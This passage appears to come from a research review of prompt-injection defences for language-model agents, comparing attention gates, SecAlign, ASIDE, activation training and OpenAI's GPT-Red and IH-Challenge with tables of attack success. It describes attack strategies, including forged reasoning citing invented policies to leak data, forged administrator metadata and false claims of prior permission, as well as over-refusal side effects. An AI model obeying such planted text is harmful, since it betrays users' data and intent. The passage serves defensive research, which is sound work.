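A cruder version used one fixed reduction for all heads. Cutting the relative weight of untrusted text to about a quarter left attack success at 11.1%. Cutting it to about a tenth lowered attack success to 1.5%, but task completion fell to 50.8%. At about a twenty-eighth, the model completed only 22.6% of tasks. With the trained gates, attack success was 1.1% and the model completed 59.6% of tasks.

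The comparison suggests that following an instruction and using the information around it depend partly on different heads. If the same heads contributed equally to both, gating each head separately would work no better than turning them all down together. This is stronger evidence than the attention patterns in *Attention Tracker*, because the words and the model's weights stayed the same and only the attention changed.

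The separation can make the agent complete fewer tasks when outside text contains instructions it should follow. On AgentDyn, which includes such tasks, the gates cut the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed with no attack present from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. The drop probably occurs because a delegated request and an attack both arrive as untrusted text, and the gates process them in the same way. Shilov and colleagues say their method suits only content meant as data and doesn't determine which instructions the user has authorised.

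### The heads that read more of the attack

Most of the trained gates reduce attention from trusted tokens to untrusted text, relative to other trusted text, but a minority increase it. Shilov and colleagues suspected that the heads where it increases help the model detect injections. They tested this on gpt-oss-20b with attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest against a simulated email assistant. The model had to summarise emails and flag any instructions planted in them. They switched on the gates in one group of heads at a time.

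| Gates switched on | Attacker's email sent (%) | Injection flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 11.03 |
| Only those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31 | 3.60 |
| Only those that increase it | 0.32 | 28.20 |
| All | 0.37 | 3.11 |

With only the minority of gates switched on, the model flagged about two and a half times as many injections as it did without gates. This supports the suspicion, but the gates were trained together, so a subset may behave in ways the full set doesn't.

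In the last row, the fully gated model sends fewer emails for the attacker than the undefended model does, but it also flags fewer than a third as many injections. Its resistance therefore doesn't seem to come from recognising attacks and rejecting them. In the previous section, models often detected an injection and obeyed it anyway. Here the model mostly fails to report the injection and doesn't obey it either, so detection and resistance can each occur without the other.

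In the minority of heads, increasing attention to the emails lowered the rate of obedience about as much as reducing attention did in the other heads. This also suggests that more attention to the attacker's text may not always mean more obedience, but all four rates are below 1%, so they are hard to compare.

### Does a gated model perceive roles better?

If role confusion makes models obey injections, an effective defence might work by reducing that confusion. Shilov and colleagues trained the role probes of Ye and colleagues on gpt-oss-20b with and without the gates. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the probes often failed to classify the undefended model's tool results as tool text. With the gates, they classified many more tokens correctly, in layers throughout the model. In tasks with an attack, the gates also lowered the Userness of the planted instructions. Shilov and colleagues take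 this as further evidence that better role perception goes along with resistance to injection.

The result fits the role confusion account, but the software had already marked which tokens were untrusted, so the model didn't infer the roles itself. When the researchers trained the probes on the gated model, they also put the neutral passages with tool tags in the untrusted channel. The gates change what those tokens can read, which leaves a trace in their activations. The probe could have learned to detect that trace, so its higher accuracy may reflect little more than the software's label.

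Sending text in tool tags through the trusted channel would test whether the probe responds to the tags or to the gates. The probe would be responding to the tags if it still classified the text as tool text, and to the gates if its classification changed with the channel. Even a clear result wouldn't show that lower Userness makes the model resist planted text, because the gates directly reduce that text's influence and could do so whether or not the model's representation of the speaker changes.

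ASIDE, the defence that rotates the vectors of data tokens before the first layer, allows a more direct test of the label. In ordinary models, a probe needs several layers before it can reliably tell instructions from data. In the ASIDE version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe could do so perfectly from the first layer. Zverev and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that distinguishes instructions from other text. In the ordinary model, 39% of the tokens in planted instructions registered as instructions along that direction, compared with 15% in the ASIDE version.

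They then took 1,000 inputs with planted instructions and gave the planted tokens the unrotated vectors that normally mark an instruction. The model carried out the planted instruction almost twice as often. The words were identical, so the change must come from the label. This is good evidence that a model can learn to use a source label in deciding whether to obey. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which have no such label in their token vectors and were not trained to rely on one.

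Making the label readable isn't enough by itself to protect the model. The older method that adds a learned offset to data tokens also let a probe separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the start. But by the later layers the probe's accuracy had dropped to about what it is on an ordinary model, and the method gave little protection. ASIDE's label stayed easier to read through all the layers.

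Zverev and colleagues tested the method on single exchanges. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-20b as an agent, the model mostly lost the ability to call tools and completed only about 9% of AgentDojo's tasks even when there was no attack. No attacks succeeded, but an agent that can't call tools can't carry out the attacker's task either.

### Training attackers against the gates

Shilov and colleagues also trained attackers with RL-Hammer, a method that had previously broken SecAlign. They trained a separate attacker on each of four targets, then tested every attacker against every target on 100 InjecAgent goals not used in training. An attack succeeded if the model's first tool call used the attacker's tool. The table gives success rates in percent, with the models reasoning at medium effort.

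| Attacker trained on | gpt-oss-20b, undefended | With SecAlign | With gates | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, undefended | 95 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 97 | 85 | 10 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 89 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87 | 31 | 2 | 36 |

The highest rates on gpt-oss-20b were 97% without a defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. On Llama-3.3-70B they were 99%, 82% and 1%.

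Attackers usually do best against the model they trained on, but the attacker trained on the gated model succeeded against that model only 3% of the time, less often than the attacker trained on SecAlign did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the first attacker received too little reward to learn from. Its success rate during training was 3.2%, compared with 80.2% for the attacker training against SecAlign.

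Another set of attackers supports this explanation. The one trained against the gated model at low reasoning effort succeeded 40% of the time during training and 36% of the time on new goals at the same effort. That is well above 10% but far below the highest rates at low effort for SecAlign (82%) and the undefended model (100%). The same attacker succeeded only 4% of the time when the gated model reasoned at medium effort, so some of the resistance in the table depends on the model's reasoning as well as on the gates.

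An attacker with access to the model's internals learns much more from each attempt than whether it succeeded. Shilov and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spend 50 rounds improving a token search specifically against the gated gpt-oss-20b. To break half of the test cases, the search needed roughly three times as much computation with the gates as with SecAlign or no defence. On AgentDojo, it needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case with the gates and 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ without them. On InjecAgent, the figures were 3 × 10¹⁶ and 0.85 to 0.95 × 10¹⁶.

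But with the full budget of 10¹⁷ operations, the search broke 90% of the InjecAgent cases with the gates, against 95% for the undefended model and 100% with SecAlign. On Llama-3.3-70B, with a larger budget and only 20 AgentDojo cases, it broke 12 without a defence, six with SecAlign and seven with the gates, so the two defences were about equally hard to break. Text in the untrusted channel can still gain enough influence to control the agent if the attacker searches for long enough. The 10% for trained attackers reflects how hard such text is to find from successes and failures alone, as well as how rare it is.

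### Two attackers, two styles

The attacker trained against SecAlign also wrote differently from the one trained against the gated model. Shilov and colleagues compare their attacks for two goals, changing who can edit a private note and booking a medical appointment. The SecAlign attacker wrote about 3,500 characters for the first and 4,600 for the second, repeatedly restating the action and asking the model to include the outcome in its response. The other attacker wrote about 1,300 characters each time. It claimed that the necessary permissions and credentials were already in place, mentioned that the response would be evaluated, and prescribed a format for it. Only the two attacks on SecAlign worked.

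The second style looks like a learned strategy, but it is little evidence that the gated model yields to claims of existing permission. A learned strategy is evidence about a target only if the target's responses shaped it, and this target hardly ever responded in a way that earned a reward. Similar claims did appear in Lambda's contest, where some winning attacks invented a prior approval.

RL-Hammer also trains each attacker against an easier second target, which for both attackers was the undefended gpt-oss-20b reasoning at low effort. Most of the reward came from this target. The attacker for the gated model succeeded against it in 98.4% of training attempts, so its claims about permission may have developed because they worked on the undefended model, or because they didn't reduce its success there. Consistent with this, its attacks succeeded 89% of the time on the undefended model at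 medium effort.

The long, repetitive style is better evidence, because the SecAlign attacker did learn from its main target. It had the same easy target but developed a different style, so feedback from SecAlign may have made the difference. Since the repetition doesn't claim any authority, it might work by giving the planted request more of the model's attention, or by exploiting SecAlign's general difficulty with prompts that contain several tasks. The attention explanation would also fit with these attacks doing best against the gated model, where a longer text can make up for a low gate.

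Neither explanation has been properly tested. Two goals are a small sample, and Wen and colleagues found that a different random seed alone can change an attacker's style. Shortening the successful attacks while keeping the request intact would show whether the repetition matters. For the gated model, the attacker trained at low reasoning effort provides better evidence than the one trained at medium effort, because it succeeded often enough for the model's responses to influence what it wrote.

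## Does training on discovered attacks teach a model whom to trust?

When developers find an attack that works, they usually train the next model to resist it. Ye and colleagues argue that this only teaches the model to recognise known attacks, and that the model still judges who is speaking by how the text sounds. Researchers at OpenAI report that training against a strong and varied attacker also protects a model in situations that weren't in the training data. Both groups accept that known attacks stop working, but they disagree about what the model has learned, and therefore about how it will respond to new attacks.

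### What each view predicts

Ye and colleagues contrast role perception with attack memorisation. A model with role perception should resist a planted command however the attacker words it, but one that has memorised attacks resists only commands that resemble those in its training.

They cite two kinds of evidence that current defences rely on memorisation. The first is that adaptive attackers often succeed almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. But an adaptive attacker looks for the cases a defence handles worst, so it could also beat a model with real but imperfect role perception. The second is their finding that wording outweighs tags in role probes. That finding comes from four open models as released and doesn't compare the same model before and after training on attacks, which is what the dispute is about.

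The two views make different predictions:

| Test | If the model memorised attacks | If its role perception improved |
|---|---|---|
| A new strategy | It works until developers train on it | It fails if it depends on imitating a role |
| A reworded version of a known attack | It works if the wording is different enough | It fails about as often as the original |
| An ordinary request that resembles an attack | The model often refuses it, even from the user | The model follows it if it comes from the right role |

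The first row has a qualification because some attacks, such as those that present a planted step as part of the user's task, don't need to imitate a role.

The last row matters most to Ye and colleagues, who argue that memorisation makes roles less useful. A model that cannot tell its own reasoning from forged reasoning can resist the forgeries only by treating all text that reads like reasoning as suspect, including its own. Its written reasoning then becomes a less reliable explanation of what it does. Similarly, a model that looks for dangerous uploads has to treat the user's own upload requests as suspect, so its judgement of what is allowed starts to replace the user's authority.

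A model could also learn a rule based on an instruction's position rather than on particular attacks or roles. SecAlign, for example, originally learned to ignore whatever instruction came last.

### GPT-Red and the history of fake reasoning

OpenAI trained the attacker GPT-Red by self-play, starting from GPT-5.5. In each round, the system selects a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may insert text. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real outsider couldn't control.

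In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced many defenders, especially ones that resisted different attacks, it learned to look for each one's particular weakness. They trained one early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, and attacks that succeeded on one model did not always work on the other eight. Training a model on such varied attacks should make memorisation harder, although a large enough model could still memorise many patterns.

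GPT-Red far outperformed people in the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition (84% versus 13% on GPT-5.1), partly because it could test drafts on the defender. Plain GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

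The attacker began training with simple orders to ignore earlier instructions and later learned to forge the defender's reasoning. In one published example, GPT-Red writes a search result with realistic content followed by text imitating the defender's reasoning. The forged text cites an invented policy and concludes that the defender should run a command that leaks data. The defender then refers to this text as though it were its own earlier reasoning and runs the command. OpenAI and Ye and colleagues found this kind of attack independently at about the same time.

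GPT-Red also used claims of authority. When it attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, it used forged metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that fake-reasoning attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05% of the time. OpenAI began using earlier versions of the attacker in training with GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-5.1 predates both, so it is a reasonable baseline.

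The GPT-5.1 baseline is also a small test of generalisation. GPT-5.1 had instruction hierarchy training without self-play, and forged reasoning still succeeded against it almost every time. Its training evidently hadn't taught it a general rule about sources that covered this new strategy. This supports the memorisation view of GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.6 trained on a much wider range of attacks and may have learned something different.

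### Why the fall fits both views

Suppose forged reasoning works only if the model takes the text for its own reasoning and then acts on it. Let *q* be the probability of the first step and *a* the probability of the second, given the first. Then

attack success rate = *q* × *a*

A rate of 95% could come from *q* = 0.95 and *a* = 1. Two quite different changes could reduce it to 10%:

| Invented case | *q*: takes the text for its own | *a*: acts on it | Success rate |
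|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.95 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Role perception improves | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10% |
| The model becomes suspicious | 0.95 | 0.105 | 10% |

In the second row, the model has learned to tell that the text came from outside. In the third, it misreads the source as often as before but has stopped trusting text of this kind. The success rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. A role probe could if CoTness is a good measure of *q*, because the CoTness of the forged text should fall in the second row and stay high in the third.

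OpenAI's results on ordinary tasks count against the simplest version of the third case, in which the model distrusts all its own reasoning. Such a model would probably do worse at difficult tasks, but OpenAI reports that general capabilities were unaffected and that tests for unnecessary refusals showed no problem. A model could still become suspicious only of reasoning that cites a policy, or that doesn't quite match its own style, without losing much performance. Ye and colleagues suspect that newer closed models have learned something close to this.

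### How new were the held-out attacks?

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks it hadn't trained on. Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Errors in the labels and grading make a perfect score impossible.

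These results are hard to explain if the model memorised exact wording, but easier if it memorised strategies. The researchers divided the attacks by strength, so the same strategy, such as forged reasoning, could appear in both halves. Holding out a domain changes the task, but the same attacker could still use the same strategies there.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition (the grader wrongly counted one as a success), but people had written those attacks for older models. GPT-Red's new attacks for the same kind of scenario succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. This is a better test because GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to the model's responses. However, GPT-Red had not been trained against GPT-5.6, so it had less opportunity to find a strategy suited to that model.

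According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI added success rates for indirect attacks to the system card on 3 August: 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The rate for direct attacks on Sol was only 0.05%. The two kinds of test differ in many ways, but a direct attack has to contradict the system prompt or the developer, whereas an indirect attack may only add an action that nobody mentioned. A model that had learned to detect contradictions would resist direct attacks better.

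OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for versions released later in August, reports a test of known attacks in connected services such as email. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000, but three earlier models had already scored between 0.998 and 1.000, so the test is now too easy to show whether anything changed between models.

Attackers trained by outside researchers succeeded much more often. Shilov and colleagues trained an RL-Hammer attacker on GPT-5.6 Luna that succeeded against the model 36% of the time, while the fixed attacks in their benchmark never succeeded. Their benchmark differs from OpenAI's, so the 36% and the 2.94% aren't directly comparable. But a low success rate for one attacker doesn't rule out a much higher rate for another that trains on the model itself.

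The strategy of the surviving attacks is better evidence than their success rate. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra had mostly stopped using urgent or official language, and presented the planted action as one more step in the user's task. This change is compatible with improved role perception, because such an attack can work even when the model correctly identifies its source. It is also compatible with memorisation, if GPT-5.6 had seen fewer attacks of this kind in training.

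### What IH-Challenge trains

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on simple conflicts between instructions. A typical task pairs a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN or always producing valid JSON, with a low-priority message left blank. During training, an attacker model writes this message, sees whether the current defender fails, and revises it. A short program checks only whether the reply obeys the high-priority instruction, so the attacker can't win by fooling a judge model.

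The researchers also state the intended hierarchy in terms of sets of replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set that satisfies the instructions of role *i*, starting with the system. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains any replies, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system prompt requires English and the user asks for French, no reply satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request. If the user then asks for a short answer, a short English reply satisfies both instructions, so the model should give one.

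Taken literally, this definition gives a planted step too much authority. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to upload a file. A response can satisfy both, so the intersection isn't empty and the page's instruction counts. Kariyappa and Suh avoid this by requiring every action to stay within what a higher-ranked party authorised. A model trained only to resolve contradictions could learn the literal definition perfectly and remain vulnerable to required-step attacks.

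Training did help on tasks quite unlike the PIN and JSON ones. The table shows the share of cases that GPT-5-Mini handled correctly before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal set of injections against agents | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TensorTrust, user attacks on a developer's instruction | 0.76 | 0.91 |
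| TensorTrust, harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first row is strong evidence that the model learned more than the training tasks. The last row casts doubt on whether it learned the full order of roles, since a model that had learned to rank system above developer should have improved there too. It may instead have become more cautious about users and tools. The training data may also have contained few conflicts between the top two roles.

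To guard against memorisation, the dataset includes tasks in which the attacker rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on a separate safety test fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model can score well on attacks by rejecting anything suspicious, so a developer who measured only attacks would have chosen the version that refused too much.

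The full training also reduced the share of chats in which graders preferred the model's answer to that of an older model, o1, from 71% to 66%.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for successes. The attackers broke 36.2% of tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). Because people could revise their attacks, this is better evidence of generalisation than results from a fixed list of attacks.

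An attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the finished model had a low success rate at first, but the rate kept rising during training. Adding a second copy of the model to check replies slowed the rise but didn't stop it. The finished model's weights didn't change during this test, so the attacker could keep exploiting any weakness it found. The model still had weaknesses, but we can't tell from the success rate alone whether they involved role perception.

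### Training the activations before the reply

Another approach trains a model's activations instead of its answers. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* uses pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains an injection. The method compares their activations at the last few tokens before the reply, usually about six template tokens that both prompts share. It minimises

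Σ ‖ h(attacked prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖²

summed over those tokens and all layers. Here h is the activation in the model under training and h₀ the activation in the original model. If training succeeds, the model starts its reply in almost the same state as if the injection weren't there.

The researchers compared this with training the model to give the clean prompt's answer. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, when the attacker wanted the reply to begin with a particular word. The rates for hand-written attacks are averages over single attempts, while those for the trained attacker are the share of examples on which at least one of eight attempts worked.

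| Model | Hand-written attacks: answer training | Hand-written attacks: activation training | Trained attacker: answer training | Trained attacker: activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 59.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8 | 34.2 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.6 | 39.3 | 57.4 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.1 | 2.0 | 98.1 | 96.3 |

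On the undefended models, the trained attacker succeeded on 91% to 100% of examples. Having eight attempts makes the attacker more likely to succeed, but it doesn't explain most of the gap for the Qwen and Gemma models. On Qwen3-8B with activation training, eight independent attempts at 0.7% each would succeed about 5.5% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded 59.3% of the time. Both methods taught these models to resist the hand-written attacks much better than attacks in general.

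The trained attacker was probably weak against gpt-oss-20b. With activation training, the trained attacker broke only 37.0% of examples in eight attempts, while hand-written attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time on average. Trying every hand-written attack on each example would therefore have broken at least 39.3% of them. The 37.0% shouldn't count as a measure of how well the defence generalises.

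Even if the training succeeded completely, that wouldn't show that the model had learned who was speaking. The training constrains the template tokens before the reply, but not how the model represents the planted text. The model could still represent that text as the user's while preventing it from affecting the reply.

A related jailbreak experiment illustrates the drawback that concerns Ye and colleagues. The researchers used the same method to train models to refuse harmful requests, then replaced each model's reasoning with arguments for compliance taken from the undefended version's reasoning. The models still refused at least 98% of the time. This makes them hard to manipulate through their reasoning, but they can't have rejected the inserted text by noticing that it had the wrong role, because it was inside genuine reasoning tags. Their answers had become partly independent of their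 reasoning.

### The rule that SecAlign learned

SecAlign's side effects provide more direct evidence of what a model learned from attack training. A training example might ask for a recipe for a given dish, with "omelette" as the data and a planted question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one is about yoga. Chen and colleagues train on such pairs with direct preference optimization. For an answer *y*, let *r*(*y*) be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training minus the same quantity under the original model. The loss is

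−log σ( β [ *r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected) ] )

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely relative to the answer about yoga, whatever reason the model has for preferring it.

To stop the model from ignoring whatever came last, Chen and colleagues had moved about half of the practice injections to the start of the data, but the data still came after the user's instruction. A model could therefore do well by following either of two rules:

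- ignore instructions in the role reserved for untrusted data;
- answer the first instruction and treat whatever follows as material for it.

Distinguishing these rules requires a prompt with several instructions but no untrusted data. With such a prompt, the first rule would have no effect, but the second would still cause mistakes. Shilov and colleagues ran tests like this on Meta-SecAlign-70B, with everything marked as trusted. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and varied the number of worked examples before the real question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

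| Test | Undefended Llama-3.3-70B | With SecAlign | With attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples | 93.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| GSM8K, one example | 93.7 | 2.0 | 93.2 |
| GSM8K, eight examples | 95.7 | 68.0 | 95.7 |
| MMLU, five examples in one message | 82.8 | 28.4 | 82.4 |
| MMLU, five examples in separate turns | 83.6 | 81.7 | 83.1 |

The model scored 92.2% without examples, so it could still do the mathematics. With one example, its accuracy fell to 2.0% because it often answered the example instead of the question, as the second rule predicts. The rule isn't absolute, since accuracy recovered to 68.0% with eight examples, and putting the examples in separate turns almost removed the problem on MMLU.

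A similar tendency appeared in conversations. Shilov and colleagues built 100 conversations, each with three unrelated requests, one of which came with untrusted data. When the data came with the second request, the SecAlign model completed that request only 43% of the time. When the data came with the first, the model completed the second and third requests 71% and 82% of the time, although they contained no untrusted text. The undefended model's completion rate stayed between 97% and 100% throughout.

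In one conversation, the user asked about Thai food and then asked how to make a dish, named in the data as chocolate chip cookies. The model wrote a recipe for pad thai, and returned to pad thai when the user then asked an unrelated question about mice and cookies. In another, the user first asked for a video title, and the model kept suggesting titles when the user later asked about programming languages and accountancy.

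The second rule may also explain a security failure. In a test where the user only wanted a summary of emails, SecAlign raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 2.1% to 12.7%. The defended model called tools in about 30% of its replies, apparently because it treated the system prompt's description of the tools as encouragement to use them. Some of these calls used the recipient and text that the attacker had supplied.

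These mistakes suggest that SecAlign learned a rule about the order and structure of instructions that happened to work on its training data. They don't fit a model that had learned only to distrust the data role, or one that had memorised the wording of attacks. Such a rule can stop an injection even if the model hasn't learned which sources to trust.

Shilov and colleagues don't claim that fine-tuning inevitably causes these failures. The training data contained only single exchanges, without worked examples or later turns, and they expect that more varied data, including longer conversations and multiple instructions, would improve the model and might remove the failures. The attention gates avoided them despite using the same preference data, perhaps because they have only 46,080 trainable parameters, compared with SecAlign's 349 million, and so have less room to learn accidental patterns.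 The gates also receive a trust label from the software, so their success doesn't show that the model learned to work out whom to trust.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most direct measurement would compare role probes before and after attack training. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it to recognise more patterns. A developer could fit a new probe to each version of the model, using neutral passages, and then give both versions the same forged reasoning inside tool tags. If attacks stopped working but the forgery's CoTness stayed high, improved role perception wouldn't be the explanation. It would be a much more likely explanation if CoTness fell for the forgery but stayed high for genuine reasoning.

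The developer would also need to check that the probed representation affects behaviour, because Userness had no detectable connection with obedience in Qwen3-30B. They could alter the role reading within each version and see whether its obedience changes, using random changes of the same size as a control. This would be a better test than exchanging activations between the two versions, because training may have changed what each direction means.

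One test that needs no access to activations is to leave a whole strategy out of training. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same number of attacks, including forged reasoning in only one of the training sets, and then attack both copies with forged reasoning. If the copy trained without it resisted nearly as well, that copy would have learned something more general than how to resist particular strategies. Sorting attacks by strength, as OpenAI did, can't show this. The developer would have to check by hand that the strategy had been excluded, because automatic labels can miss it when it appears in different words.

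Placing the same command in different roles would test whether the model responds to the command's wording or its source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undefended model follows a command 95% of the time from the user and 60% from a web page. If training lowered those rates to 20% and 5%, that would suggest the model had learned to reject the command's wording. If only the web page rate fell, to 5%, that would suggest it had learned to treat the sources differently. The command has to be one the user is allowed to give, or refusal training will lower the user rate for unrelated reasons.

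Tests should also vary the order of the inputs. In some trials, the untrusted document should come before the user's request, and in others a trusted instruction should replace an earlier trusted one. A model that follows the first instruction it sees will fail these tests even if it does well on ordinary injections. The test set should also include worked examples and later turns, which exposed SecAlign's rule when standard security benchmarks hadn't.

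Finally, developers could train new attackers on the finished model and sort the successful attacks by the signal they imitate. If most still forge a user message or the model's reasoning in unfamiliar wording, the model probably still relies on wording to identify roles. If most add a plausible step to the user's task, the model may still be weak at deciding what the user authorised. Probes could then show whether the model correctly identified the source of these attacks.
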